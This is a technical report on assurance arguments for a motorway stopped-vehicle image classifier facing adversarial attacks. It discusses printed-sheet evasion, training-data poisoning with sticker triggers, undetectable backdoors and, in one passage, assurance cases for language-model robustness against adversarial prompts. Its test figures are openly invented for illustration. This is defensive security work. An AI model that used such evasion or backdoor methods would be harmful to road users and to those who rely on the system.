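For each design, 15 misses in 500 independent stops would support G14 with 95% confidence, because the upper bound on the miss rate would be just under 5%. A11 needs its own test because an attacker might choose a spot where the radar is weak. J1 needs regular review because, if staff find 40 sheets in the first year, the limit for the classifier falls to 2.5% and a classifier that misses 3% no longer passes.

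## Published argument patterns for machine learning

Goal G14 sets a limit for the classifier, but the operator has to arrange its proofs, test reports and records into an argument that the classifier meets that limit. An argument pattern is a reusable argument that leaves out the details of any particular system. Most published patterns for machine learning concern safety in ordinary use. The few that concern attacks have gaps that matter for the motorway, especially on poisoning.

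### Slots and choices

In GSN, curly brackets mark the details that a pattern leaves for the user to fill in. One pattern begins with the claim that "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements". The operator would replace the bracketed words with "Version 3.1 of the stopped-vehicle classifier". Patterns can also contain a branch that the user repeats for each requirement, or a choice between types of evidence, such as tests, proofs or both. The user has to justify that choice.

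Reusing arguments saves work and spreads good practice, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that it can be dangerous if the argument doesn't suit the new system. For example, the argument that two cameras rarely fail together works for broken lenses but not for a printed sheet that can fool both cameras at once.

Software can also fill in a pattern's slots. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) explores this approach, which could save a lot of drafting. However, even a well-written sentence in the slot for test results is not evidence unless somebody has run the test.

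### AMLAS stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), from the University of York, contains the best-developed set of patterns (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS has six stages, each with a pattern and a list of activities that produce the documents the pattern needs.

| Stage | Top claim of the pattern | Main support |
|---|---|---|
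| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it | Arguments about its development and deployment |
| 2. Requirements | The model meets those requirements as developed | Specific requirements for the model, validated by experts or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data for development and verification is sufficient | Data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and validation results |
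| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each specific requirement | Tests on unseen data, formal proofs or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its allocated requirements in the real system | Integration tests and monitoring |

Paterson and colleagues apply the stages to a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. In Stage 1, safety engineers require the detector to find a sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, and to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. The pattern assumes that the engineers have allocated the right requirements. If their hazard analysis left out attackers, the later stages could all succeed without anyone considering whether a printed sheet could fool the detector.

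Robustness first appears in Stage 2, when the team turns the safety requirements into measurable requirements for the model. These must always cover both performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that resemble the training data but differ from it, for instance because of flooded roads or a failed sensor. The stop-sign detector has to keep its score for finding and locating signs above a fixed limit across four levels of rain, four of fog, four glare settings, three light levels, three degrees of obscuration and three of damage. None of these 1,728 combinations includes a pattern designed to fool the detector.

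The operator can still address attacks in Stage 2. Under the guidance, a security requirement belongs among the model's safety requirements only if it affects how safety-critical the output is. G14 qualifies because a sheet that hides a stationary lorry clearly has that effect. But the operator has to add G14, because the pattern's own branches cover performance and ordinary robustness.

Stage 3 requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The photographs with yellow stickers could easily pass on relevance and balance, since they show real vehicles on real roads. Their labels are wrong, so an accuracy check is the most likely to find them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that experts review a subset of the data. If 640 of a million images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 47% chance of including at least one. A reviewer who found one would probably correct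 it as an ordinary labelling mistake.

In Stage 4, the developers record why they chose the model type, settings and training process. The motorway supplier could explain here why it used adversarial training and how much that training reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Stage 5 comes closest to attack testing. The verification work must be sufficiently independent of development. Testers collect verification data to test the model "to breaking point", and the developers must not see this data. Paterson and colleagues recommend an "adversarial mindset". In their example, this produces pictures combining fog, low light and partly hidden signs, which are difficult conditions but not deliberate attacks. A motorway tester could reasonably add printed sheets as an attack.

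AMLAS also accepts formal proofs in Stage 5. Hawkins and colleagues warn that proving a network stable when pixel values change by less than 0.06 does little to show how it will behave in rain, and this warning applies to G6 as well. Paterson and colleagues therefore suggest verifying the network against a model of fog, so that the result relates to a condition a safety engineer can recognise.

The 2021 guidance mentions deliberate attacks only in Stage 6, where "adversarial behaviours" are listed as one possible cause of erroneous inputs, alongside noise and a complex environment. The team has to log the errors it predicts, then argue that the system will detect them and respond acceptably. On the motorway, the radar could provide part of that response, but the argument covers only errors the team has predicted.

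The 2025 version of the deployment pattern replaces this log with a log of deployment assumptions. The pattern's main claims concern changes to hardware and software, integration tests and assurance throughout the system's life. The operator could use the new log to record and monitor assumption A2, that nobody can alter pictures between the camera and the classifier. The printed sheet fits this log less well because it can fool the classifier without violating any assumption about the equipment.

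### Experience with AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues report that researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, emergency braking for pedestrians and a program that recommends doses for sepsis patients. The wildfire team published a complete argument built around two hazards, a missed emergency and a false alarm, which are similar to the motorway's hazards. However, the reported applications concern safety and provide no evidence that the patterns work against attackers.

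Paterson and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to define precise metrics for the model's safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective. They also say that AMLAS needs other guidance to cover the wider system. AMLAS mainly suits supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the motorway classifier does. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example. The adapted method has not yet been applied to a physical robot.

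### Patterns that address attacks

Zeroual's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Assurer la sécurité de l'architecture logicielle en utilisant des modèles d'argumentation*, includes a security argument template for systems with machine-learning components. The template's top claim is that the system's software architecture is secure. The argument separates conventional security requirements from those specific to machine learning. For the machine-learning requirements, the user can choose formal verification, testing or monitoring, and the evidence includes verification results, test results, performance metrics and expert validation.

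The template is based on a list of 11 threats, three of which are specific to machine learning: model extraction, data extraction and adversarial examples. Poisoning is not listed separately. "Tampering" might cover an intruder who changes the supplier's stored images, but not the attacker with the yellow stickers, who never enters the supplier's systems.

Zeroual acknowledges that there was no established secure architecture for such systems and no existing pattern for their special security requirements. The countermeasures in the template are therefore abstract. For example, one entry states that a mechanism called SM.8 protects against adversarial examples, but a user would still have to find a defence that does. The template also assumes that the team has identified all the security requirements. Zeroual assumed this because Microsoft's STRIDE classification, the usual method of finding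 threats, does not cover the new attacks on machine learning.

The thesis illustrates its approach on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, with a scenario in which adversarial examples cause a collision. ACAS Xu is well suited to formal verification because its networks have far fewer inputs than image classifiers.

Another of Zeroual's patterns covers the development of deep neural networks, as did the earlier *Security Argument patterns for Deep Neural Network Development* (Zeroual, Hamid and colleagues, 2023). The pattern's top claim is that the network's development satisfies its security requirements. The argument is divided into a data stage and a model stage, and the model stage into claims about the network's architecture, its training and the finished network. The user has to verify the finished network against each requirement. Zeroual leaves the data stage undeveloped,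 so the pattern has no argument for the stage where the yellow-sticker attack begins.

*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) presents two example assurance cases for language models, both with a top claim about robustness to adversarial attacks. The case for programming tasks divides the argument by programming language and task. Its evidence includes tests that translated code still works as intended and scans for common vulnerabilities. The case for ordinary language separates attacks written by people from attacks generated by software, and relies on filters that block or rephrase suspicious inputs.

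Momcilovic and colleagues also put objections into the diagrams. In the programming case, they object that an attacker might switch context or find an unusual input that the defences do not cover. They expect some attacks to succeed, and judge a case partly by how well the developers respond. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose output a person can check, but much less so on a motorway, where the first successful attack may cause a crash.

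The two cases are illustrations and do not show that a particular product is robust. They cover only models that receive no further training, since retraining would require new evidence. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) addresses record-keeping for such updates by representing a GSN argument as data that software can search, for instance to find every goal that depends on an old version of the model.

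### Threats, stages or clauses

These patterns divide a security argument in different ways, and the choice of pattern affects which mistakes a reviewer is likely to notice. The table adds another way, which is to divide the argument by the clauses of a standard.

| Argument over | Typical sub-goal | Further claim it needs | Likely gap on the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | The classifier resists printed sheets | The list covers every threat that matters | An attack nobody has listed |
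| Life-cycle stages | The supplier collected its training data securely | Sound work at each stage produces a resistant classifier | A careful process with a fragile result |
| A standard's clauses | The supplier met the clause on testing | Meeting every clause is enough | A compliant but fragile classifier |

An argument over threats suits evasion because each sub-goal can lead directly to an attack test. Zeroual's STRIDE pattern also requires the user to show, for every threat, that the countermeasure works and does not break the system's ordinary functions. The motorway supplier would have to show that adversarial training reduced the misses caused by printed sheets and that the classifier still met G3.

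Organizing the argument by life-cycle stage works better for poisoning, which tests of the finished classifier can miss. When a reviewer reads a claim about data collection, they are led to ask who could upload images and what the supplier recorded in its download log.

A pattern can also combine these methods. One of Zeroual's patterns starts with asset protection and secure development, then covers the life-cycle stages, and then individual threats to the architecture. The first part follows an earlier pattern in which a system counts as adequately secure if it meets the asset-protection and development requirements of a relevant security standard.

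That inference is the weak point of an argument over clauses. With EN 18282 as the future standard, the motorway version would look like this:

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G15 | Goal | Version 4.0 resists the attacks in the operator's attacker model well enough for this motorway |
| St2 | Strategy | Argument over conformity to EN 18282 |
| G13 | Goal | Version 4.0 conforms to EN 18282 |
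| G16 | Undeveloped goal | Any classifier that conforms to EN 18282 resists those attacks well enough for this motorway |

The supplier can support G13 by checking each clause. G15 follows only if G16 is also true, and G16 is a claim about every classifier that could conform. One conforming classifier that missed a fifth of the lorries behind printed sheets would refute G16.

A standard could provide much of the support for G16 by setting a suitable limit on successful attacks, as the FIDO Alliance does for fake fingerprints and faces. Where the supplier chooses its own limit, the operator has to judge whether the limit and the test result are good enough. If they are, they support G15 directly and the operator no longer needs G16.

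The thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes a machine-learning model that identifies security requirements in regulations such as UN-R155, the UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation. Regulations often do not label these requirements, and the model can make mistakes when a text uses specialised terms or refers to security only indirectly. A person should therefore check the clauses it rejects as well as those it selects.

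No published pattern appears to convert MITRE ATLAS entries into assurance goals. An operator could write one goal by hand for each relevant technique, but would need its own tests as evidence because ATLAS does not measure how well its mitigations work.

### Finding the weak steps

A completed pattern can look convincing because every box has text in it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) supplies generic templates for defeaters and for confidence in evidence, which a team can add to its main argument. Its developers held two defeater workshops with the UK Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany. A similar workshop for the motorway should include someone who designs attacks, since traffic engineers may never have considered poisoned photographs.

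Suppose a participant in the workshop points out that the threat list has no separate entry for poisoning. This defeater challenges Zeroual's assumption that the team has identified all the security requirements. More tests with printed sheets cannot resolve it, so the operator has to either add a claim about the training data or state that the argument does not cover poisoning.

A confidence argument explains why readers should trust a particular part of the main argument. AMLAS uses black squares, called assurance claim points, to mark where one is needed. In Stage 2, these squares link the claim that the model meets its requirements to the separate arguments about data and learning. Separating confidence arguments from the main argument is useful for the sticker attack, because reviewers could find a reason in the download log to distrust the model even if the test report is correct.

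In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. They assess the argument's logic and probabilities, look for defeaters, and consider the doubts that remain. This standard seems out of reach for evasion unless the claim is narrow or, like G9, has a date.

Probabilities can also mislead if the argument is incomplete. Suppose the operator lists ten attacks and is 99% confident that it has dealt with each one. If the judgements are independent, its confidence that it has dealt with all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Deleting five attacks from the list raises this to about 95%, although the classifier is unchanged and the argument now covers fewer attacks. The calculation is useful only if reviewers have already accepted the list.

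### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount evidence against it. An assurance case may encourage this because its author starts with the desired conclusion. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. The problem extends beyond research projects because railway and automotive standards require safety cases.

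The motorway supplier could make this mistake without being dishonest. Its engineers might design a few printed sheets, see that the classifier still recognises the lorries, and stop testing. If a sheet did fool the classifier, they might blame the lighting and repeat the test. The resulting GSN diagram would be misleading even though every statement in it was true.

One reply is that people can be biased under any system of approval, since an assessor working through a checklist may also want the product to pass. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2014) agreed that a link between confirmation bias and safety-case regimes would be important and worrying if real. To establish that link, researchers would have to show that safety cases make the bias worse than the alternatives do, not just find examples of biased safety cases.

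Another reply is to change how people prepare and review the case. Independent verification in AMLAS helps because the testers have less reason to protect the developers' work. Defeaters help if the team looks for them seriously, but a supplier can fill a diagram with weak objections that it knows how to answer. Further published guidance covers topics where a working group saw weaknesses or poor practice in assurance cases.

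There is less evidence on whether assurance cases improve decisions. Hobbs ran an experiment on the narrower question of whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) studied practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* and note that many methods for assessing confidence exist but little is known about their use in practice. Neither study set out to compare approval decisions made with and without an assurance case.

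Researchers could make that comparison by giving two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a classifier, with a GSN argument for one group and ordinary reports for the other. The evidence would contain a known flaw, such as attack tests that used only sheets the supplier had trained the classifier to resist. The researchers could count how many reviewers in each group found the flaw and how many approved the classifier anyway. They should also include a sound classifier, because a method that made reviewers reject everything would otherwise appear to work perfectly.

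## A worked assurance argument

None of the published patterns fully covers poisoning, so the motorway operator has to build its own argument. The argument concerns version 3.2 of the classifier, which the supplier trained in October 2026 after removing the 640 suspect images, and uses the evidence available on 1 March 2027. Every test result and date in it is invented.

The top claim is:

> No attacker in the operator's attacker model can make version 3.2 miss more than 5% of stopped vehicles.

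As before, this attacker fully knows the classifier, can use printed objects and can poison a few public training images, but cannot alter pictures after the camera takes them or tamper with the model. The 5% limit, the 20 seconds allowed for recognising a vehicle and the cap on false lane closures come from G14 and its context. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) likewise checks England's existing radar for both misses and false detections, the latter against a target of under 15%.

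### The argument in outline

The operator divides the top claim mainly by type of attack, using the list of attacks in NIST's taxonomy (2025). The operator also follows AMLAS in arguing about training data separately from tests of the finished model.

| No. | Claim | Evidence (invented) | Document behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator has considered every attack open to this attacker | Claims 1.1 and 1.2 | |
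| 1.1 | Staff assessed every evasion and poisoning class in the March 2025 taxonomy | Written record for each class | NIST AI 100-2 |
| 1.2 | Staff assessed every relevant technique in the July 2026 case collection | Written record for each technique | MITRE ATLAS |
| 2 | Nothing the attacker puts in the scene raises the miss rate above 5% | Claims 2.1 and 2.2 | |
| 2.1 | None of 12 designs of printed sheet does so | 500 filmed stops per design; the worst design hid 14 vehicles | ETSI's report on security testing |
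| 2.2 | Most test pictures keep the correct label under every small change | 620 proofs, 180 counterexamples, 200 undecided | ISO/IEC 24029-2 |
| 3 | The attacker's images have not put a backdoor in the classifier | Claims 3.1 to 3.3 | |
| 3.1 | The supplier can trace every public training image | Download log | ETSI EN 304 223 |
| 3.2 | The cloud company's access controls worked during training | Audit reports for July to December 2026 | BSI's AIC4 and C5 |
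| 3.3 | The training process resists five known triggers | Trial runs with planted images | Draft prEN 18282 |
| 4 | The roadside classifier is the one the supplier tested, and it receives unaltered pictures | Network security test and comparison of file hashes | ETSI EN 304 223, for the hashes |
| 5 | Claims 1 to 4 stay true while version 3.2 is in service | Monthly reviews of new attacks, and repeated tests | Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 and ETSI EN 304 223 |

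The outline leaves out attack-potential ratings because the top claim sets no limit on the attacker's effort. It also leaves out conformity with Article 15, which would add no measurement of version 3.2.

For claim 4, the operator could use MITRE's *SAFE-AI* framework to choose and assess security controls that protect the camera network against the threats in ATLAS. If the supplier rounds the weights to suit the roadside computers, testers have to attack the rounded version, because NIST reports that lower numerical precision makes a model easier to attack.

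The radar is the reason the operator can tolerate a 5% miss rate, but it does not belong under claim 4 because the classifier misses just as many vehicles with it as without it. The radar also needs attack tests. Models that combine several kinds of input are not necessarily harder to fool, according to NIST, and researchers have found efficient ways to attack several inputs at once. The motorway radar works separately from the classifier, which probably makes a joint attack harder, but the operator should check this.

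Claim 5 is easy to neglect once a system has passed its first tests. ORR reported detection rates of 91% to 97% when National Highways first tested a software fix for its radar on three motorway schemes. Later in 2023, the overall rate across 21 schemes was 89%. Ames (2025) reports in *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* that a third of the systems tested in 2024 missed the minimum detection rate. Those tests covered only 12 locations because National Highways had switched off equipment at many others during roadworks. These figures come from different sites and methods, so they do not measure a decline, but they are a good reason to keep testing.

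Monitoring cannot replace those tests, because Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. NIST cites this result as an obstacle to noticing attacks in progress. ETSI recommends analysing logs for unexpected behaviour, including the effects of poisoning. A log that compares the classifier's output with the radar's would be more useful than one that contains only the classifier's confidence. ETSI also requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which would give a researcher who designs a better sheet a way to report it.

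### A range for 1,000 pictures

The evidence for claim 2.2 comes from 1,000 test pictures of stopped vehicles. The perturbation budget allows every pixel value to change by up to 2/255. Testers run an attack and a verifier on each picture, with three possible results:

- For 620 pictures, the verifier proves that every allowed change leaves the correct label in place.
- For 180, the testers find an allowed change that makes the classifier miss the vehicle. These include any pictures that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, because a change of zero is within the budget.
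- For 200, the attack fails and the verifier runs out of time.

The robust share is the fraction of pictures on which no allowed change causes an error. It is lowest if all the undecided pictures are fragile and highest if they are all robust:

620/1,000 = 62% ≤ robust share ≤ (620 + 200)/1,000 = 82%.

This range comes from unfinished computation, so testers can narrow it without taking more pictures. If a better verifier proved 90 of the undecided pictures and a stronger attack broke 60, the range would become 71% to 76%. A supplier that reports only one end of the range can mislead. One supplier might count every picture that the attack failed to break as robust and advertise 82%, while a competitor with identical results counts only proofs and advertises 62%. NIST describes the same problem in research papers, whose assumptions and methods differ so much that their results are routinely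 impossible to compare.

Applying the result to other pictures widens the range. If the 1,000 pictures were an independent random sample of what the cameras record, sampling error would widen the range to about 59% to 84%, with 95% confidence. Similarly, ISO/IEC's definition requires a stability criterion to hold throughout a domain, not just for a set of examples.

An average can also hide a weak spot. Suppose 100 of the pictures were taken at dusk, and 30 are proved robust, 50 broken and 20 undecided. The robust share at dusk is then only 30% to 50%, and an attacker can wait for dusk. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 would reveal this if the team treated dusk as a separate part of the domain, because each part has to meet its own threshold.

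### Why the range does not give a 5% miss rate

The 180 broken pictures do not refute the top claim, even though 18% is well above 5%. The attacks that broke them change pixel values after the camera takes the picture, which this attacker cannot do.

The proofs don't support the top claim either. Even if a printed sheet never changed any pixel value by more than 2/255, they would show only that no sheet makes the classifier fail on more than 38% of the test pictures. To lower that limit to 5%, the verifier would have to prove robustness for at least 950 of the 1,000 pictures. The result would still apply only to single pictures, while the top claim concerns vehicles that stay in view for 20 seconds.

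The filmed tests in claim 2.1 come closer, because they use real sheets, count vehicles and meet the 5% limit. But they cover only 12 designs and only the stops that the testers filmed. Connecting all this evidence to the top claim requires four linking claims that no document supplies. The table gives each linking claim a defeater and a severity. Severity is one of the fields in *Defeater Cards*.

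| Label | Linking claim | Defeater | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The perturbation budget covers every physical attack open to the attacker | A printed sheet can turn a dark pixel almost white | The 620 proofs no longer support claim 2 |
| L2 | The test pictures and filmed stops represent the road | Testers discarded the stops that were hard to film | The true miss rate may be above 5% |
| L3 | Untried attacks are no stronger than those the testers tried | A thirteenth design of sheet hides 30% of vehicles | The top claim is false |
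| L4 | The training data contains no undetected poisoning | The log for version 3.1 was complete while its backdoor was in service | One car with the right sticker could be missed every time |

#### L1: the budget covers physical attacks

L1 is false for the printed sheet, which makes large changes to a small part of the picture. A picture with a proof may still fail when the sheet appears in it, and one of the 180 broken pictures may withstand every printable sheet. The range of 62% to 82% is therefore not even a cautious estimate of resistance to sheets.

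A better-chosen domain might help. ISO/IEC gives the example of proving that the label for a car stays the same when the image rotates by up to 5 degrees, a change an engineer can recognise in the physical world. No document defines a comparable domain for printed sheets, so the operator has to support claim 2 with the filmed tests.

#### L2: the tests represent the road

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires representative test data and recommends keeping its content as independent of the training data as practical. A team can do both and still drop the difficult cases from its test data.

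This may have happened with England's radar. Highways Magazine reported that the 21 schemes in the 2023 tests produced 3,850 alerts. National Highways excluded 3,286 of them as unverified, for instance because the recorded video did not show the vehicle stopping. A fifth of the remaining 564 events, or about 113, were stops in a live lane, and the rest were in emergency areas. The published detection rate of 89% therefore depends mainly on stops in emergency areas, which are less dangerous. National Highways found an improvement under both its old and new test methods, so the software fix probably worked, but this does not show that the 564 events were typical.

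The motorway operator can treat discarded stops the same way as undecided pictures. Suppose the testers discarded another 20 stops for the worst design because the film was incomplete. Counting all 20 as misses gives 34 misses in 520 stops, or 6.5%, which is over the limit. The operator would then need to recover the film or repeat those stops before relying on claim 2.1.

#### L3: untried attacks are no stronger

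Twelve designs are a small sample. Even if the testers had drawn them at random from all the designs attackers might use, 12 passes would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 22% of designs exceed the limit, since 0.78¹² is about 5%. The sample is not random, and an attacker will look for designs the testers missed.

NIST regards performance against unforeseen attacks as part of a defence's effectiveness, and recommends that the people who propose a defence also try to break it. They often skip this work because it is difficult and slow. The operator could pay an outside team to spend a month designing new sheets to defeat version 3.2. If the team found no sheet that worked, L3 would be stronger, but the claim would still depend on the team's skill.

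L3 also affects the upper end of the range for the 1,000 pictures, because a stronger attack could break some of the undecided ones. The proofs fix the lower end at 62%.

#### L4: no undetected poisoning

For version 3.2, the supplier removed the 640 images it could trace to one photo-sharing site. If the attacker had uploaded another 260 to a different site, those 260 would still be in the training data, and the total of 900 would be within the 0.1% that the attacker model allows.

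The supplier should retrain the network from scratch, because NIST describes backdoors that survive when a developer retrains only the last few layers on clean data. The supplier could also try a method by Khaddaj and colleagues that finds and removes the training samples behind a backdoor. That method assumes the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which may be hard to check if nobody has seen the backdoor.

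The most serious defeater for L4 comes from Goldwasser and colleagues, who introduced a kind of backdoor that is undetectable even in theory. It is not yet clear whether attackers could use it in practice. If they could, no inspection of the finished classifier would support L4, and the operator would have to rely on evidence about the people and companies with access to training.

There are probably more defeaters than these four. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies objections found in published safety cases, and a reviewer could use it as a checklist. No user study has tested it yet, so there is no evidence on how many objections reviewers would miss without it.

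### What each document contributes

The documents cover different parts of the argument, and several of them support the same claim with different kinds of evidence.

| Document | Claim it supports | Evidence it yields or demands | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN/CENELEC's edition of ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | The testers chose suitable methods | Overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods | How much evidence of each kind is enough |
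| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | 620 listed pictures are stable (2.2) | A proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result | The size of the budget, and other pictures |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Measured rates meet a limit, and still do in service (5) | Test results compared with a threshold set in advance | Threshold values, and any test for poisoning |
| NIST AI 100-2 | The operator considered the known classes of attack (1.1) | A classification of attacks and defences | Likelihood of each attack, and tolerable risk |
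| MITRE ATLAS | The operator considered attacks that others have carried out (1.2) | Case reports and techniques | Attack rates, and the effect of mitigations |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Listed attacks fail (2.1) | Attack tests on the trained model | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Common Criteria methodology | The cheapest known attack takes a stated effort | A laboratory's score for each successful attack | Cheaper attacks that the laboratory missed |
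| ETSI EN 304 223 | The supplier can trace its data and tests its releases (3.1, 4, 5) | Threat models, logs, hashes and test records | A required level of resistance |
| BSI's AIC4 | The cloud company's controls worked (3.2) | An independent auditor's report | A pass mark for attack tests, and the customer's own settings |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The supplier has a legal duty to make the system resilient | Measures against evasion and poisoning, where appropriate | A test method and a numerical limit |
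| Draft prEN 18282 | Each threat has a measure and a test (3.3) | Technical documentation, including poisoning tests | Conventional network security |

No row fully supports any of the four linking claims. ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to supporting L3, because a proof covers attacks that nobody has tried. However, the proof applies only to the listed pictures and only within a budget that excludes the printed sheet. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires the representative data that L2 depends on, but leaves the team to show that its data are representative.

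### A claim that the evidence supports

The operator can keep the 5% limit if it narrows the attack, the place and the date:

> With 95% confidence, none of the 12 printed designs tested by 1 March 2027 makes version 3.2 miss more than 5% of stopped vehicles on the monitored stretch in daylight, provided the filmed stops represent that stretch and nobody alters the pictures or the model.

The confidence level applies to all 12 designs together. If any design had a true miss rate above 5%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of hiding 15 or fewer vehicles in 500 independent stops.

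This claim no longer needs L1 because it does not use the proofs, and it no longer needs L3 because it names the designs. It also avoids L4, since a car with a hidden trigger is a different attack from the 12 sheets. L2 remains an explicit condition, which the operator can support by accounting for every discarded stop.

The argument can include two further statements. First, between 62% and 82% of the 1,000 listed pictures are robust at a budget of 2/255, which would matter only if an intruder could alter the camera feed. Second, the supplier has removed every public image that it could link to a reported poisoning attack by 1 March 2027.

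The narrower claim is still useful for deciding whether to put version 3.2 into service. NIST notes that testing before deployment can rule out many attacks, so that a successful one takes more effort than some attackers will accept. A driver who copies one of the 12 designs will probably fail and would have to invent a new one. ETSI requires the supplier to tell the operator about threats the supplier cannot resolve, which here include new sheet designs and undiscovered triggers. The operator then has to plan for both by keeping the radar in service and making sure that staff can close the lane when the classifier reports a clear road.
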